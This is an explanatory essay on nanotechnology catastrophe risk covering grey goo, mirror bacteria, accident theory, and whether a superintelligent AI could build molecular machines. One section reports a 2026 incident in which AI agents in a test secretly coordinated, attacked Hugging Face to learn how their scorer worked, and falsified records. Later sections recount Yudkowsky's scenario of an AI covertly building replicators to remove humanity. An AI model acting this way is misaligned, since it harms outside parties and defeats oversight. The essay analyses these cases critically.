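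Finney used plants as his example because Freitas had calculated that they dissipate 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon. This number seems to be a mistake. Burning sugar releases about 40 megajoules per kilogram of carbon in the sugar, so 38 is roughly the energy that plants store, not the heat they dissipate.

Finney also objected that detecting the machines is not the same as stopping them. Freitas gave three reasons to expect the defenders to win:

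- They could prepare large numbers of defensive machines in advance.
- Their machines could concentrate on fighting, while the attacking ones also had to copy themselves.
- It takes less effort to wreck a complicated machine than to build one.

Bradbury added that beams of neutrons could disrupt replicators cheaply. These points are sensible, but each assumes that somebody has already built a defence. Against the airborne dust, for example, Freitas proposed covering the whole planet with a net of very fine fibres. Small flying robots, launched from a million sites with 88 kilograms of robots at each, would carry the net down through the atmosphere. Without such a fleet in storage, three and a half hours of warning would be useless. Bradbury more or less conceded this when he wrote that 20 months would make little difference if nobody took the threat seriously.

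Finney's last objection in this message was that the two sides were badly matched. To guard against a deliberate attack, Freitas proposed about 10²¹ patrolling robots, enough to inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth once a year. Finney thought these would be among the most sophisticated machines imaginable, yet the attacking machines could not even use energy as well as a leaf. Grey goo "could have wiped out the world ten times over" before the robots finished their patrol. Bradbury replied that monitoring could begin with existing infrared satellites and improve as the threat did. That is a reasonable plan for finding a hot spot, but it doesn't explain what to do about one. Finney's objection seriously weakens Freitas's claim about defence, though not his limits on growth.

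In a second message a day later, Finney (2000) described a more dangerous attack. Somebody spreads dormant machines around the world for months, and then they all start growing at once, so no single hot spot stands out. He calculated that the machines would need only six or seven doublings, a matter of minutes, to go from the first detectable warming to enough heat to boil water everywhere.

The planet would not boil, because heating the whole atmosphere to 100 °C would take more than four times the energy in all living things. But air carries heat away poorly, so the machines could still cook the vegetation around them. A thermometer forty times as sensitive would detect the machines only five or six doublings sooner, so Finney was right that monitoring heat from satellites would give very little warning of such an attack.

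### Why an accident is unlikely

All these calculations assume that somebody has built a machine that can survive in the wild. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that manufacturers would have no reason to build one. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler wrote that serious designs had stopped including small free-living replicators more than ten years earlier, because a factory with its machines fixed in place is simpler and more efficient. He wished he had described molecular manufacturing from the start as a bulky machine with a fan and "small rubber feet", no more mobile than a desktop printer.

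A replicator in the wild has to find food, break down thousands of substances and make all its own parts from the results. It must also power itself, carry a complete set of instructions, and survive sunlight, water and oxygen. An arm in a factory receives one purified gas, electricity and a stream of commands, so a fault would not make it start eating leaves. Freitas had already written in 2000 that machines able to eat the biosphere would take a long and deliberate effort to design, and were very unlikely to arise by accident.

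A factory that needs trillions of arms may still have to multiply its machinery. Freitas and Merkle describe two ways to allow this without creating a replicator that can work on its own. In a "broadcast" design, the machines contain no plans, and an outside computer sends them every instruction. In a "vitamin" design, the machines cannot make some essential part and have to receive it from outside.

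One proposal that combines the two begins with a single robot arm on one of two surfaces that face each other. The arm builds another on the opposite surface, then both build more, and the number of arms keeps doubling until the surfaces are full. But as Freitas and Merkle explain, the arms only assemble parts that people have made by lithography, and they depend on outside power and control signals. Cutting off the parts, power or signals stops the copying.

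Drexler compared such equipment to a blacksmith's tools, which a smith can use to make a second set but which do nothing on their own. Drexler called systems like this "autoproductive". Freitas and Merkle objected that "auto" means "self", so the word suggests the opposite of what he meant.

The vitamin design is cheap as well as safe. If a factory can make a fraction C of its own parts, each tonne of imported parts yields 1/(1 − C) tonnes of machinery. That is 10 tonnes at 90 per cent and 100 tonnes at 99 per cent. A manufacturer who went from 99 per cent to full self-sufficiency would save very little and would lose the dependence on imported parts that makes the system safe.

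Some other safeguards are weaker than they look. Limiting a machine to ten generations of descendants, for example, does not limit the total number of machines if each one can make any number of copies. Freitas and Merkle point out that the safeguard works only if it limits both generations and copies per machine.

The argument that nobody has a reason to build a free-living replicator also has exceptions. Self-sufficiency is valuable wherever supplies are expensive to deliver, and in 1980 a NASA study considered factories on the Moon that would copy themselves from local rock. Such factories would have no living things to consume on the Moon, but a navy or a company cleaning up oil spills might want something similar on Earth. Someone might also build a replicator out of malice. *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations* (Stevens, Forgan and O'Malley James, 2015), a study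 of how astronomers might recognise dead civilisations, accepts that careful engineers could avoid grey goo but still counts replicators used as weapons among the ways a civilisation could end. Drexler also thought the main danger was what people would choose to do with the technology.

### Have bacteria got there first?

Bacteria are already microscopic machines that turn their surroundings into copies of themselves, and they have had more than three billion years to get better at it. Their numbers are limited by shortages of nutrients such as iron, and by viruses and other microbes that kill them. A new replicator would have to compete with them for the same food.

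A machine that eats living matter has to work in water, at moderate temperatures, with catalysts flexible enough to bind one kind of molecule and release another. Cells use proteins for this. The tools that have placed carbon atoms on silicon would be useless in water. An engineer who solved these problems might reinvent the bacterium. If so, grey goo would grow no faster than bacteria do and could not consume the world in two hours.

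But evolution has not tried every design. It works by small changes that must each leave the organism able to survive, so it cannot reach a good design if the intermediate forms could not survive. Commercial solar panels turn more than 20 per cent of sunlight into electricity, while most crops store 1 or 2 per cent of it as food. This partly supports Drexler's claim about artificial leaves, but solar panels need factories, and a leaf that also had to grow itself might be much less efficient.

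More than two billion years ago, microbes that released oxygen as waste changed the whole atmosphere and probably killed many organisms that could not tolerate it. The change took many millions of years, so it is a precedent for the scale of grey goo but not for its speed.

The easiest target for an artificial replicator might be a material that bacteria hardly touch. Freitas suggested tyre rubber and the tar in asphalt, which are rich in energy, much the same everywhere and connected by roads. A machine that consumed only asphalt would need far simpler chemistry than one that consumed everything. Freitas estimated that the world's asphalt weighed about 0.6 per cent as much as its living things, so such a machine could ruin the roads without threatening the biosphere.

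### Mirror bacteria

The nearest biological counterpart to grey goo is a mirror bacterium, which nobody has made. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right gloves, but life uses only one form of each in its main machinery. Proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Its chemistry would work just as well, but its molecules would interact poorly with those of other organisms.

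In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science that mirror bacteria could cause unprecedented harm, and published a supporting technical report of about 300 pages. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, listed first on the article, had been trying to make mirror cells but stopped because of the risk. The group thought mirror bacteria were at least ten years away and would require major technical advances.

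They were mainly concerned that natural enemies would not recognise the bacteria. A virus that infects bacteria has to attach to particular molecules on the cell's surface and then get the cell to read its genes, but a mirror cell could not read them. An amoeba might swallow a mirror bacterium but would have trouble digesting it, because the amoeba's enzymes fit molecules of the usual handedness.

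Immune systems have a similar weakness. Many of their sensors respond to the shapes of common bacterial molecules. Some immune cells also cut up an invader's proteins and display the pieces, which is how the body learns to make suitable antibodies, but the cutting enzymes work poorly on mirror proteins. In people, many other animals and perhaps plants, an infection might therefore grow for a long time before the body reacted.

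Mirror bacteria would be no faster or more efficient than ordinary ones, so Freitas's heat limit would not slow them. They would need the same elements as other life, so they would not run short of sulphur. They could do enormous damage without converting the biosphere into copies of themselves, just by infecting crops, animals and people that had no defence against them.

There are good reasons for doubt. Most of the sugars and amino acids in nature would be the wrong way round for a mirror bacterium to eat, and it would have to compete for the rest with microbes that can eat nearly everything. The scientists behind the warning replied that some nutrients have no handedness. Many disease-causing bacteria also rely on molecules that grip or poison molecules in the body, and mirror versions would not fit. But ordinary bacteria without such specialised molecules can kill patients whose immune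 systems have failed, simply by growing. Skin, stomach acid and other defences that don't depend on shape would still work. The evidence on immunity comes mostly from experiments with single mirror molecules, because there is no mirror bacterium to test, and nobody knows how well one would survive outdoors.

The 2024 group recommended that nobody try to create mirror bacteria, and that funders refuse to pay for it, unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe. Scientists discussed this at several meetings in 2025, including one at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June, and most participants agreed that nobody should make a living mirror cell. The agreement is voluntary. Scientists still disagree about how far research on the mirror-image parts of cells should go. This research could lead to medicines that last longer in the body, but it would also bring a complete mirror cell closer.

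## Why might such a catastrophe come without warning?

Joy thought that disaster could arrive suddenly because nobody can foresee how complicated systems will behave. Past accidents support a weaker claim. Experts have badly misjudged a bomb, a nuclear reactor and, in July 2026, a large group of AI agents, but in each case somebody already had a sign of trouble that either didn't reach the people in charge or didn't change their plans. Nobody has built a molecular replicator, so there is no record of accidents with them.

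### Why Joy expected a surprise

Joy's first reason was complexity. When many parts affect one another, a change to one part spreads in ways that are hard to predict, especially if people are among the parts. His examples were antibiotics, whose overuse led to resistant bacteria, and DDT, which led to resistant mosquitoes. The antibiotic example is weaker than it looks, because doctors overused the drugs even though resistance had been predicted. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that doses too small to kill microbes would make them resistant.

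He also argued that a series of small, sensible advances can add up to great power and great danger. A tool that places carbon atoms is useful, and so are an arm that makes such tools and a factory that makes such arms, so even a careful person might not find a step at which to stop.

Joy's third reason was that the last step might be small. The last step to the atomic bomb was enormous because the United States had to build huge plants to make the uranium and plutonium. He thought the breakthrough to "wild self-replication" might come as suddenly as the news that scientists had cloned a mammal.

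Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose each machine makes an average of R working copies before it breaks. If R is below 1, the line started by a single machine dies out after an average total of 1/(1 − R) machines, which is 100 when R is 0.99. If R is above 1, the expected number of machines keeps growing for as long as supplies last. A small engineering improvement that raised R from 0.99 to 1.01 would therefore be enough to move the machines from the first case to the second.

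But people can predict a sharp threshold before they reach it. Neutrons in a nuclear reactor multiply by the same rule. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago measured the neutrons as they built the first reactor layer by layer, and predicted which layer would start a self-sustaining reaction. Anyone developing replicators could count copies in the same way. And an arm that needs a factory's supplies has an R of zero outside the factory, however well it works inside.

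Outsiders would learn of this progress only if the developers published it. The cloned sheep Dolly astonished the public in 1997, although her makers had reported cloning lambs from embryo cells a year earlier. But the Canadian company that places carbon atoms worked for years before it published an experiment.

### A bomb two and a half times too strong

Experts can also get the physics wrong. On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The physicist Michael Nielsen recounts in *Which Future?* (2026) that its designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons, equal to 6 million tons of TNT, but got 15 megatons.

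The fuel contained two kinds of lithium. The designers had counted on lithium-6, which produces tritium when a neutron hits it. Tritium is a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily and releases a great deal of energy. Only 40 per cent of the lithium was lithium-6, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. The designers expected the rest, lithium-7, to do nothing, but fast neutrons produced tritium from it as well.

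Nielsen uses the test to argue that destructive possibilities are "latent in nature" and exist whether or not anyone has looked for them. He also describes how physicists investigated in 1946 whether a hydrogen bomb might ignite the nitrogen in the air and end almost all life, and correctly concluded that it would not. Their success is only mildly reassuring, because if a bomb had ignited the air, nobody would have survived to record the mistake.

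The size of the explosion was less surprising than Nielsen suggests. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, a history published by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, write that 15 megatons "was not a total surprise". Eleven days before the test, the designers had sent the test's scientific leaders a maximum figure for safety planning, and the scientists thought the explosion could be this large. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had already set the aircraft's safe distance for an even larger explosion, which may have saved lives. The website Nuclear Weapon Archive puts the expected range at only 4 to 8 megatons, but Kunkle and Ristvet cite the designers' message itself.

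Most of the harm came from radioactive fallout, which overexposed about 665 islanders to radiation. Kunkle and Ristvet conclude that the fallout would have reached inhabited atolls even if the bomb had performed as expected, because a 7-megaton test later that spring produced a cloud of about the same size. Before a 10-megaton test in 1952, planners had moved the nearest islanders onto a ship, a precaution that would have worked whatever the size of the explosion. Instruments then found puzzlingly little fallout. The planners tried to avoid evacuations for the 1954 tests, partly because of this lucky result and partly because their budget had shrunk.

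Researchers who build with single molecules have already had small surprises. The Canadian company's tools released their carbon even though calculations slightly favoured it staying attached. That mistake harmed nobody, but the 1954 mistake was dangerous because the bomb released so much energy at once. A wrong prediction about a chemical reaction would cause a catastrophe only if the result could spread.

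### Small faults and tangled systems

Accidents also happen when engineers understand every part. After the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that accidents are inevitable in some systems. A relief valve at the plant had stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Another instrument indicated too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, as they had been trained to do. About half of the reactor's core melted. A similar valve had stuck at a plant in Ohio in 1977, but nobody had warned the operators in Pennsylvania.

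Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, explain the two conditions in Perrow's theory of normal accidents. One is interactive complexity, which means parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned or can quickly understand. The other is tight coupling, which means a change in one part rapidly affects the rest, leaving operators little time to work out what is happening. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the design of the system, not because they are common.

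Perrow also thought that safety devices could make matters worse by adding complexity. Engineers had installed a piece of zirconium in the Fermi reactor in Michigan for extra safety. In 1966 it broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

Perrow's accidents begin with something breaking, but Dulac and colleagues point out that a system can fail while all its parts work. Their example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. When it lowered its legs during descent, the movement probably produced brief signals like those of a touchdown. The software then shut down the engines, as it was programmed to do, and the spacecraft crashed. Its designers had not considered how the legs and the software would affect each other.

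Dulac and colleagues find Perrow too pessimistic because he considers only one remedy, adding backups. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen the connections between its parts. Air traffic controllers, for instance, keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. Some precautions, such as lifeboats, work even when nobody foresaw the cause of an accident. A molecular factory that depends on outside parts and commands has the same kind of protection.

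The theory is more troubling for the proposed defences against grey goo. Joy feared that a shield of defensive machines would develop something like an autoimmune disease and attack the living world. Freitas wanted enough patrolling robots to inspect every plant and animal cell once a year. If they wrongly destroyed one cell in a billion at random, a person would lose about 30,000 of some 30 trillion cells a year and would not notice. But robots built to the same design would make the same mistakes. Dulac and colleagues describe an airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the same seals off each of them. If every robot mistook the same kind of healthy cell for a threat, more robots would do more damage.

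### Agents that found another way

In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing how well AI agents, which work unattended, could exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that during the test about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data.

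Some of the test's tasks were impossible because of errors that nobody had noticed. Agents with these tasks looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. METR concluded that the agents attacked a company mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers. They had already worked out what the answers should be, but they considered them useless because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check.

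Nobody had planned how the agents would divide the work either. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Agents that joined the attack recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside what OpenAI had asked them to do.

Developers had known for years that a program rewarded for a score may find an unintended way to get it. In 2016 OpenAI described one that learned to collect points in a boat-racing game by going round in circles instead of finishing the race. There were also more direct signs. Redwood Research, an AI safety group that took part in the investigation, notes that OpenAI itself said agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44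 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

The attack still surprised specialists. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, called it "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and OpenAI later paused some of its training. The investigators had only six days at OpenAI. To read the records, they relied heavily on AI programs that they describe as often unreliable, and the agents had falsified small parts of some records. METR's account of the agents' motives could therefore be wrong in places, but the investigators had the messages themselves, so there is little doubt that the agents worked together.

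### Would replicators evolve?

Joy expected intelligent robots to make "evolved copies" of themselves, and he recalled stories in which machines mutate to escape the limits their creators set. If replicators could evolve, later copies of even a safe design might become dangerous.

Machines can evolve only if they pass on their instructions with occasional errors. Some of the altered machines must still work, and a few must copy themselves better than the originals. Living things tolerate errors well. In an experiment on a human enzyme that repairs DNA, only about a third of random changes to single amino acids stopped the enzyme from working.

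Engineers expect designed machines to tolerate errors much less well than living things do. A protein with one unusual amino acid will often still fold into nearly the right shape, but a stiff gear with a misplaced tooth jams. Most errors would produce a broken machine, which leaves no descendants.

Designers could also prevent machines from passing on errors. Suppose each machine's tape ends with a 128-bit number calculated from all the instructions before it, and the machine repeats the calculation and stops if the result is different. A random error would pass this check about once in 2¹²⁸ (3 × 10³⁸) cases. Freitas's grey goo would contain about 7 × 10³² machines. Even if every tape were damaged, the chance that any machine would pass is about two in a million.

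The checking device might be faulty. But altered plans would spread only if a new machine had both a faulty checker and an error that happened to remove the checker from its plans. If each fault had a one-in-a-billion chance, they would occur together once in 10¹⁸ copies. In a factory with 5 × 10¹⁵ arms, each carrying its own plans, that would happen about once every 200 generations. The altered arm would still have to work and would still need the factory's supplies. In a broadcast design, where an outside computer sends every instruction, the arms have no plans to pass on.

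All this assumes that designers want to prevent evolution, but they may use it on purpose, because it can find designs nobody knows how to work out. Koza evolved electronic circuits this way, and Arnold evolved enzymes. In about 1990 the biologist Thomas Ray wrote a program of 80 instructions that copied itself inside a simulated computer, with occasional errors. A parasite of only 45 instructions soon appeared, which copied itself by using its neighbours' instructions. Ray had designed the programming language so that random changes would often leave a working program. Ordinary computer viruses are not written in such a language, and programmers have created nearly all their new strains.

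Engineers could get much of the benefit safely by evolving designs in a simulation and building only the best one, with its tape protected. The risk is greater if varied machines copy themselves outside a computer, or if engineers build replicators from DNA and proteins, which already tolerate errors. Mirror bacteria would evolve as ordinary bacteria do. They might get better at using whatever food they found, and a drug that killed most of them would favour any that could resist it, as in Joy's example of antibiotics.

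### From software to molecules

Software agents have already used harmful methods that nobody planned. The July attack fits much of Perrow's theory, because the agents, the faulty test and the computer system they shared affected one another in unexpected ways. It also happened quickly. According to METR, more than 50 agents were using the message board within a few hours of the first message.

AI developers are in one respect worse off than the designers of the 1954 bomb, because nobody can yet calculate the worst that a trained AI model might do. The bomb's designers missed an important reaction, but the maximum explosion they calculated still turned out to be about right.

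There is much less evidence that molecular machines could cause a catastrophe without warning. Researchers have been wrong about individual reactions, and experience in other industries suggests that a factory with trillions of arms would have accidents nobody foresaw. These accidents would probably ruin products or equipment. It is still conjecture that one could release a replicator able to live outdoors, or that a diamondoid machine could evolve into such a replicator.

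A simple assembler also could not do what the agents did in July. It follows its tape, and if something blocks it, it stops or makes a faulty part. It would look for a way around the obstacle only if a much more capable program controlled it.

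## Could a superintelligent AI build molecular machines and use them against people?

A superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, might design molecular machines that people cannot, and might want them for its own purposes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, argues that it could use them to kill everyone. Molecular machines already work in living cells, and much stronger ones seem physically possible. Nobody knows whether an AI could build them within a few years, starting from today's laboratories, because that depends mainly on how many experiments it would need. AI has already sharply reduced the number of experiments needed in protein design, where it can learn from decades of data, but almost no such data exist for diamondoid machinery.

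### The argument from living cells

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect that the first AI systems much smarter than people will wipe out humanity. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work.) The second item claims that a sufficiently capable AI with a moderately good connection to the outside world could soon stop needing human industry. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI orders custom proteins from commercial laboratories and persuades or bribes someone who doesn't know its purpose to combine them. The proteins form a crude factory, which builds tougher machines that copy themselves, which he calls "diamondoid bacteria".

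An AI whose goals left out human welfare would have a reason to remove people if it could, even if it did not hate them. *AGI Ruin*, a later version of the list published by Yudkowsky's research institute, MIRI, explains that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to interfere.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the wider case in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Most of their discussion of molecular machines is on the book's website, in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, which begins with cells. A protein called kinesin carries cargo along fibres inside nerve cells at up to 200 steps a second. Algae are solar-powered factories a few thousandths of a millimetre wide that copy themselves in less than a day. Every cell contains ribosomes, which build whatever protein their instructions specify. Proteins can also make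 other materials, such as the mineral in bone and the lignin that stiffens wood, so a factory that started with proteins could go on to use other materials.

They then argue that biology is far from the physical limits because evolution is a slow and poor designer. A gene that gives its carriers a 3 per cent advantage takes about 770 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. (Their figure for a population of a million, 2,763 generations, appears to be a mistake, since their formula gives 921.) Evolution is also bad at producing designs that need several changes at once. If five genes are useful only together and each occurs in a tenth of the population, one individual in 100,000 has all five. A tiny arm for placing atoms would be useless until it was complete, so evolution would be unlikely to produce one even if an engineer could do so fairly easily.

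Their third step concerns materials. A folded protein keeps its shape largely through forces at least ten times weaker than the bonds between carbon atoms in diamond. In 1998 Freitas calculated what an artificial red blood cell with stronger bonds might do. His design was a hollow sphere of diamond or sapphire, a thousandth of a millimetre across. Filled with oxygen at 1,000 atmospheres, a hundredth of the pressure he thought it could withstand, it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural cells. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this exact design might not work, but they use it to show how much room for improvement there may be.

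Finally, they argue that a superintelligence could find a way to build such things. They regard this as mostly a problem of thinking and don't expect testing to take very long.

### What "lower bound" means here

Yudkowsky offers nanotechnology as an example of the least that such an AI could do. If one design failed, the AI could try another, or use something nobody has imagined. The takeover story in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book does not involve atomically precise manufacturing, and they write that people would lose to a superintelligence even if such manufacturing were impossible. Showing that diamondoid bacteria cannot exist would therefore not refute their wider claim.

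The phrase, though, blurs what physics allows with what an AI could build in its first few years. Drexler's calculations, if they are right, set a lower bound on what physics allows, but they don't show what an AI could build that soon, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge. Yudkowsky chose the example because it had been analyzed in unusual detail. If the best-studied route turns out to be doubtful, that is a reason to be somewhat less confident about routes that nobody has described, though it might be a small one for a reader who was convinced by the general argument.

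### A physicist's objections

The most thorough criticism of the example is *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023) by titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist who simulates materials at the nanometre scale. titotal found that Yudkowsky had coined the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" and that the nearest real research was on diamond mechanosynthesis. titotal then asked Philip Moriarty, who had led the British attempt at mechanosynthesis, what had gone wrong.

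Moriarty replied that his group had spent ten months on diamond and got only a few poor images. A microscope's tip often loses the arrangement of atoms that makes it sharp. Researchers can usually restore it on silicon by pressing it gently into the surface, but on diamond they have to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. Diamond surfaces are also harder to prepare, so the group switched to silicon. The collaboration's theorists had spent years calculating which tool would best place carbon on diamond, while the experimenters could barely get an image of the diamond's surface. titotal thought this was the kind of practical problem that theorists miss, and guessed that at the current pace a molecular factory would take at least 60 years, if it ever worked.

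Moriarty told titotal that reliably picking up an atom and putting it down was much harder than sliding it about. The Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies has since reported doing this with pairs of carbon atoms on silicon. Yudkowsky could fairly say that a better designer would have thought sooner of the company's main trick, swapping the tip and the workpiece. But the company still needed years of laboratory work, and it has not built anything on diamond.

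titotal's second objection concerned simulation. An AI that could predict every reaction on a computer would hardly need a laboratory, and physicists have known the governing equation since 1926. The trouble is solving it, because the behaviour of each electron depends on all the others. On a coarse grid with ten points in each direction, one electron has 1,000 possible positions. The 28 electrons in a single unit of table salt have 1,000²⁸, or 10⁸⁴, possible arrangements, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

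Researchers use approximations instead. The most popular, density functional theory, typically takes about a thousand times as long for ten times as many electrons. Its estimates of the energy needed to start a reaction are often wrong by a tenth of an electronvolt or more, which at room temperature changes the predicted speed by a factor of about fifty or more. The Canadian company's calculations slightly favoured the wrong outcome for its main reaction.

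Better approximations will help. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported Skala, a version of density functional theory learned by a neural network. Its typical error was about 0.04 electronvolts in the energy needed to pull a small molecule apart. That error would change a reaction's predicted speed only about fivefold, though a tool pressing on a crystal is a much larger and messier system. A designer can also choose reactions that strongly favor the desired outcome, where errors matter less. Imperfect simulation therefore rules out some designs and slows the search, but it doesn't make the task impossible.

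The last objection was that experiments are slow. Yudkowsky points out in his list that AlphaZero, a game-playing program, surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. titotal answered that a program can play 100,000 games of Go a minute, whereas a good chemical simulation can take weeks and an experiment needs people to order parts, prepare samples and maintain equipment. Much of the work is finding out why the last experiment failed, and the cause may be something theory could not reveal, such as a colleague contaminating the samples.

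In November 2023 Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he now mostly spoke of "covalently bonded" bacteria, because "diamondoid" made people worry that there was no known way to build diamond. titotal objected that ordinary bacteria are full of covalent bonds, the strong bonds in which atoms share electrons, and, more importantly, that machines that assemble things often need weak forces so that they can let go. This is Smalley's problem of sticky fingers again, and a good reason to doubt that stronger bonds are always better. But a machine could have a stiff frame and still use weak forces where it grips.

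### The strongest answers

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, thought that titotal had answered the wrong question. He agreed that ordinary human science would probably not deliver atomically precise manufacturing within a lifetime. What he wanted to know was whether a million superintelligences could work it out in a few years. Their estimates, which both men called guesses or something close to it, differ less than the argument suggests:

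| Claim | Kokotajlo | titotal |
|---|---|---|
| A diamondoid factory that copies itself is possible in principle | 80% | 0 to 10% |
| Some self-copying machine that outdoes living things is possible in principle | 95% | Above 95%, by an unknown margin |
| A million superintelligences would build a powerful molecular factory within a few years | About 50% | Probably not |
| That factory would be diamondoid | About 5% | No figure |

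Both therefore expected that machines better than bacteria could exist, and neither had much confidence in diamond. They disagreed about speed. Nobody knows whether the task needs ten times as much research as people have done or a billion times as much, so Kokotajlo proposed giving each tenfold increase some share of the probability. As an illustration, he gave each increase a 5 per cent chance of being enough if the smaller amounts had failed. At that rate, a millionfold increase would succeed about 26 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁶). Reaching his 50 per cent would take nearly fourteen tenfold increases at that rate, or six at about 11 per cent each.

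The method is sensible, but "research" includes things that AI would increase by very different amounts. A million fast-thinking superintelligences might do a million times as much thinking, but the number of microscopes would not grow by the same factor.

titotal saw a dilemma here. If the AI relied on people in laboratories, the work would go at human speed. If it wanted to replace them, it would first need an automated laboratory, which people would have to build over several years. Kokotajlo answered that people following an AI's instructions need not work at their usual pace, and that with an obedient country to help, an automated laboratory might take a year or two. He also warned against judging the future by recent rates of progress. Somebody in 1600 who did that would have put aeroplanes thousands of years away. titotal replied that "at least 100 years" would have been a perfectly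 good forecast in 1600, and that for every invention that changed the world a hundred others proved too expensive or didn't work.

An obedient country is a large assumption. Yudkowsky's example needs only one unwitting helper, but it would work only if the AI needed very few attempts. A single order of proteins might attract no attention, but thousands of rounds of experiments would involve staff, suppliers and failures that somebody would have to explain. The more experiments the AI needed, the longer the project would take and the harder it would be to hide.

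titotal also doubted that so many AI systems would cooperate, expecting some to betray the plan to people in return for an advantage. The way agents worked together in the attack on Hugging Face makes this less reassuring than it was in 2023.

### How much trial and error can thought replace?

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that thinking a thousand times faster would not produce inventions a thousand times faster. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they compare research to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast cuts the travel to twelve minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the trip is only 2.5 times as fast. Likewise, if titotal's estimate of 60 years is right and half of that is waiting for experiments, the work would still take 30 years even if thinking took no time. To finish in three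 years, the AI would also have to cut the time spent on experiments to a tenth.

They believe it could, and they describe several ways. An intelligent researcher can find answers in data that already exist, replace a slow test with a faster one, or run many unreliable tests at once and combine the results. It can build equipment that runs experiments faster. It can also skip a test by building a device that will work whichever of its ten best guesses is right.

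One of their examples is Einstein's theory of gravity. New observations during the 1919 eclipse confirmed it, but it already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had measured decades earlier, so a careful thinker did not have to wait for the eclipse. The example shows what thought can do with old data, but it is a weaker guide to chemistry, where the basic equation is already known and the hard parts are solving it and finding out what is really on the sample.

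Another example is the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early because researchers kept improving their methods, mapping most of the genome in the last two years. But they were repeating one well-understood operation billions of times, which is the kind of work that better machines speed up most. Nobody knows yet which operations a molecular factory would need.

They also mention space probes, which engineers have to get right without trial runs in space. Probes usually work, after an enormous amount of thought, but they are built largely from parts that engineers have tested for years on Earth. Even so, some fail, as the Mars Polar Lander did.

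Yudkowsky's best example is protein folding. In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most proteins well on ordinary hardware. Critics had questioned how even a superintelligence could do this without a computer the size of a planet. They were wrong about what a computer could do, but the program learned from about 170,000 structures that experimenters had worked out by trial and error over half a century, rather than solving the quantum equations.

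Mechanosynthesis has no such collection. The Canadian company's papers describe about 740 attempts at seven operations. Even according to MIRI's list, an AI could not practise building nanotechnology through a million failed attempts, because that would cost too much. The AI would have to carry over what it had learned from cheaper tasks. Yudkowsky and his critics disagree mainly about whether it could.

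### What AI has done at the bench

Protein design is the best measure of how far thought can replace experiment. In 2023 David Baker's group tested proteins that an AI model called RFdiffusion had designed to stick to chosen targets. About 19 per cent worked, roughly a hundred times the rate of the group's earlier method. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported that its system AlphaProteo had success rates of between 9 and 88 per cent on seven targets and failed on an eighth. In 2025 BindCraft, a freely available program from a Lausanne-led group, averaged 46 per cent over twelve targets.

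These rates change what a small laboratory can do. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding a good design, a researcher has to test about 3,000 if one in a thousand works, but only 14 if one in five works. Even at the higher rate, a machine with ten new parts would almost never work at the first attempt, because the chance that all ten designs would succeed is about one in ten million. But a researcher who tested 20 versions of each part separately, 200 tests in all, would have about an 89 per cent chance of finding a working version of every part. In this field, AI has therefore done what Yudkowsky and Soares expect and reduced the number of experiments needed a hundredfold.

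However, sticking to a target is one of the easiest functions to design into a protein. Enzymes are harder to design, and most designed enzymes are still much slower than natural ones. The test above also checks each part alone, but parts that work individually can fail to work together in a machine.

A factory made of proteins would also be soft. In the discussion of titotal's article, a commenter called Muireall pointed out that the appeal of diamondoid machinery is that stiff parts do the same thing every time. Without stiffness, each step succeeds only some of the time, and the machine needs other machines to repair and recycle its parts, as a cell does. titotal also questioned whether soft machines would be a good route to stiff ones, seeing no obvious advantage in holding a tool with a wobbly protein arm instead of a computer-controlled microscope. One advantage is that trillions of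 proteins can work at once, but the same chemical problems would remain.

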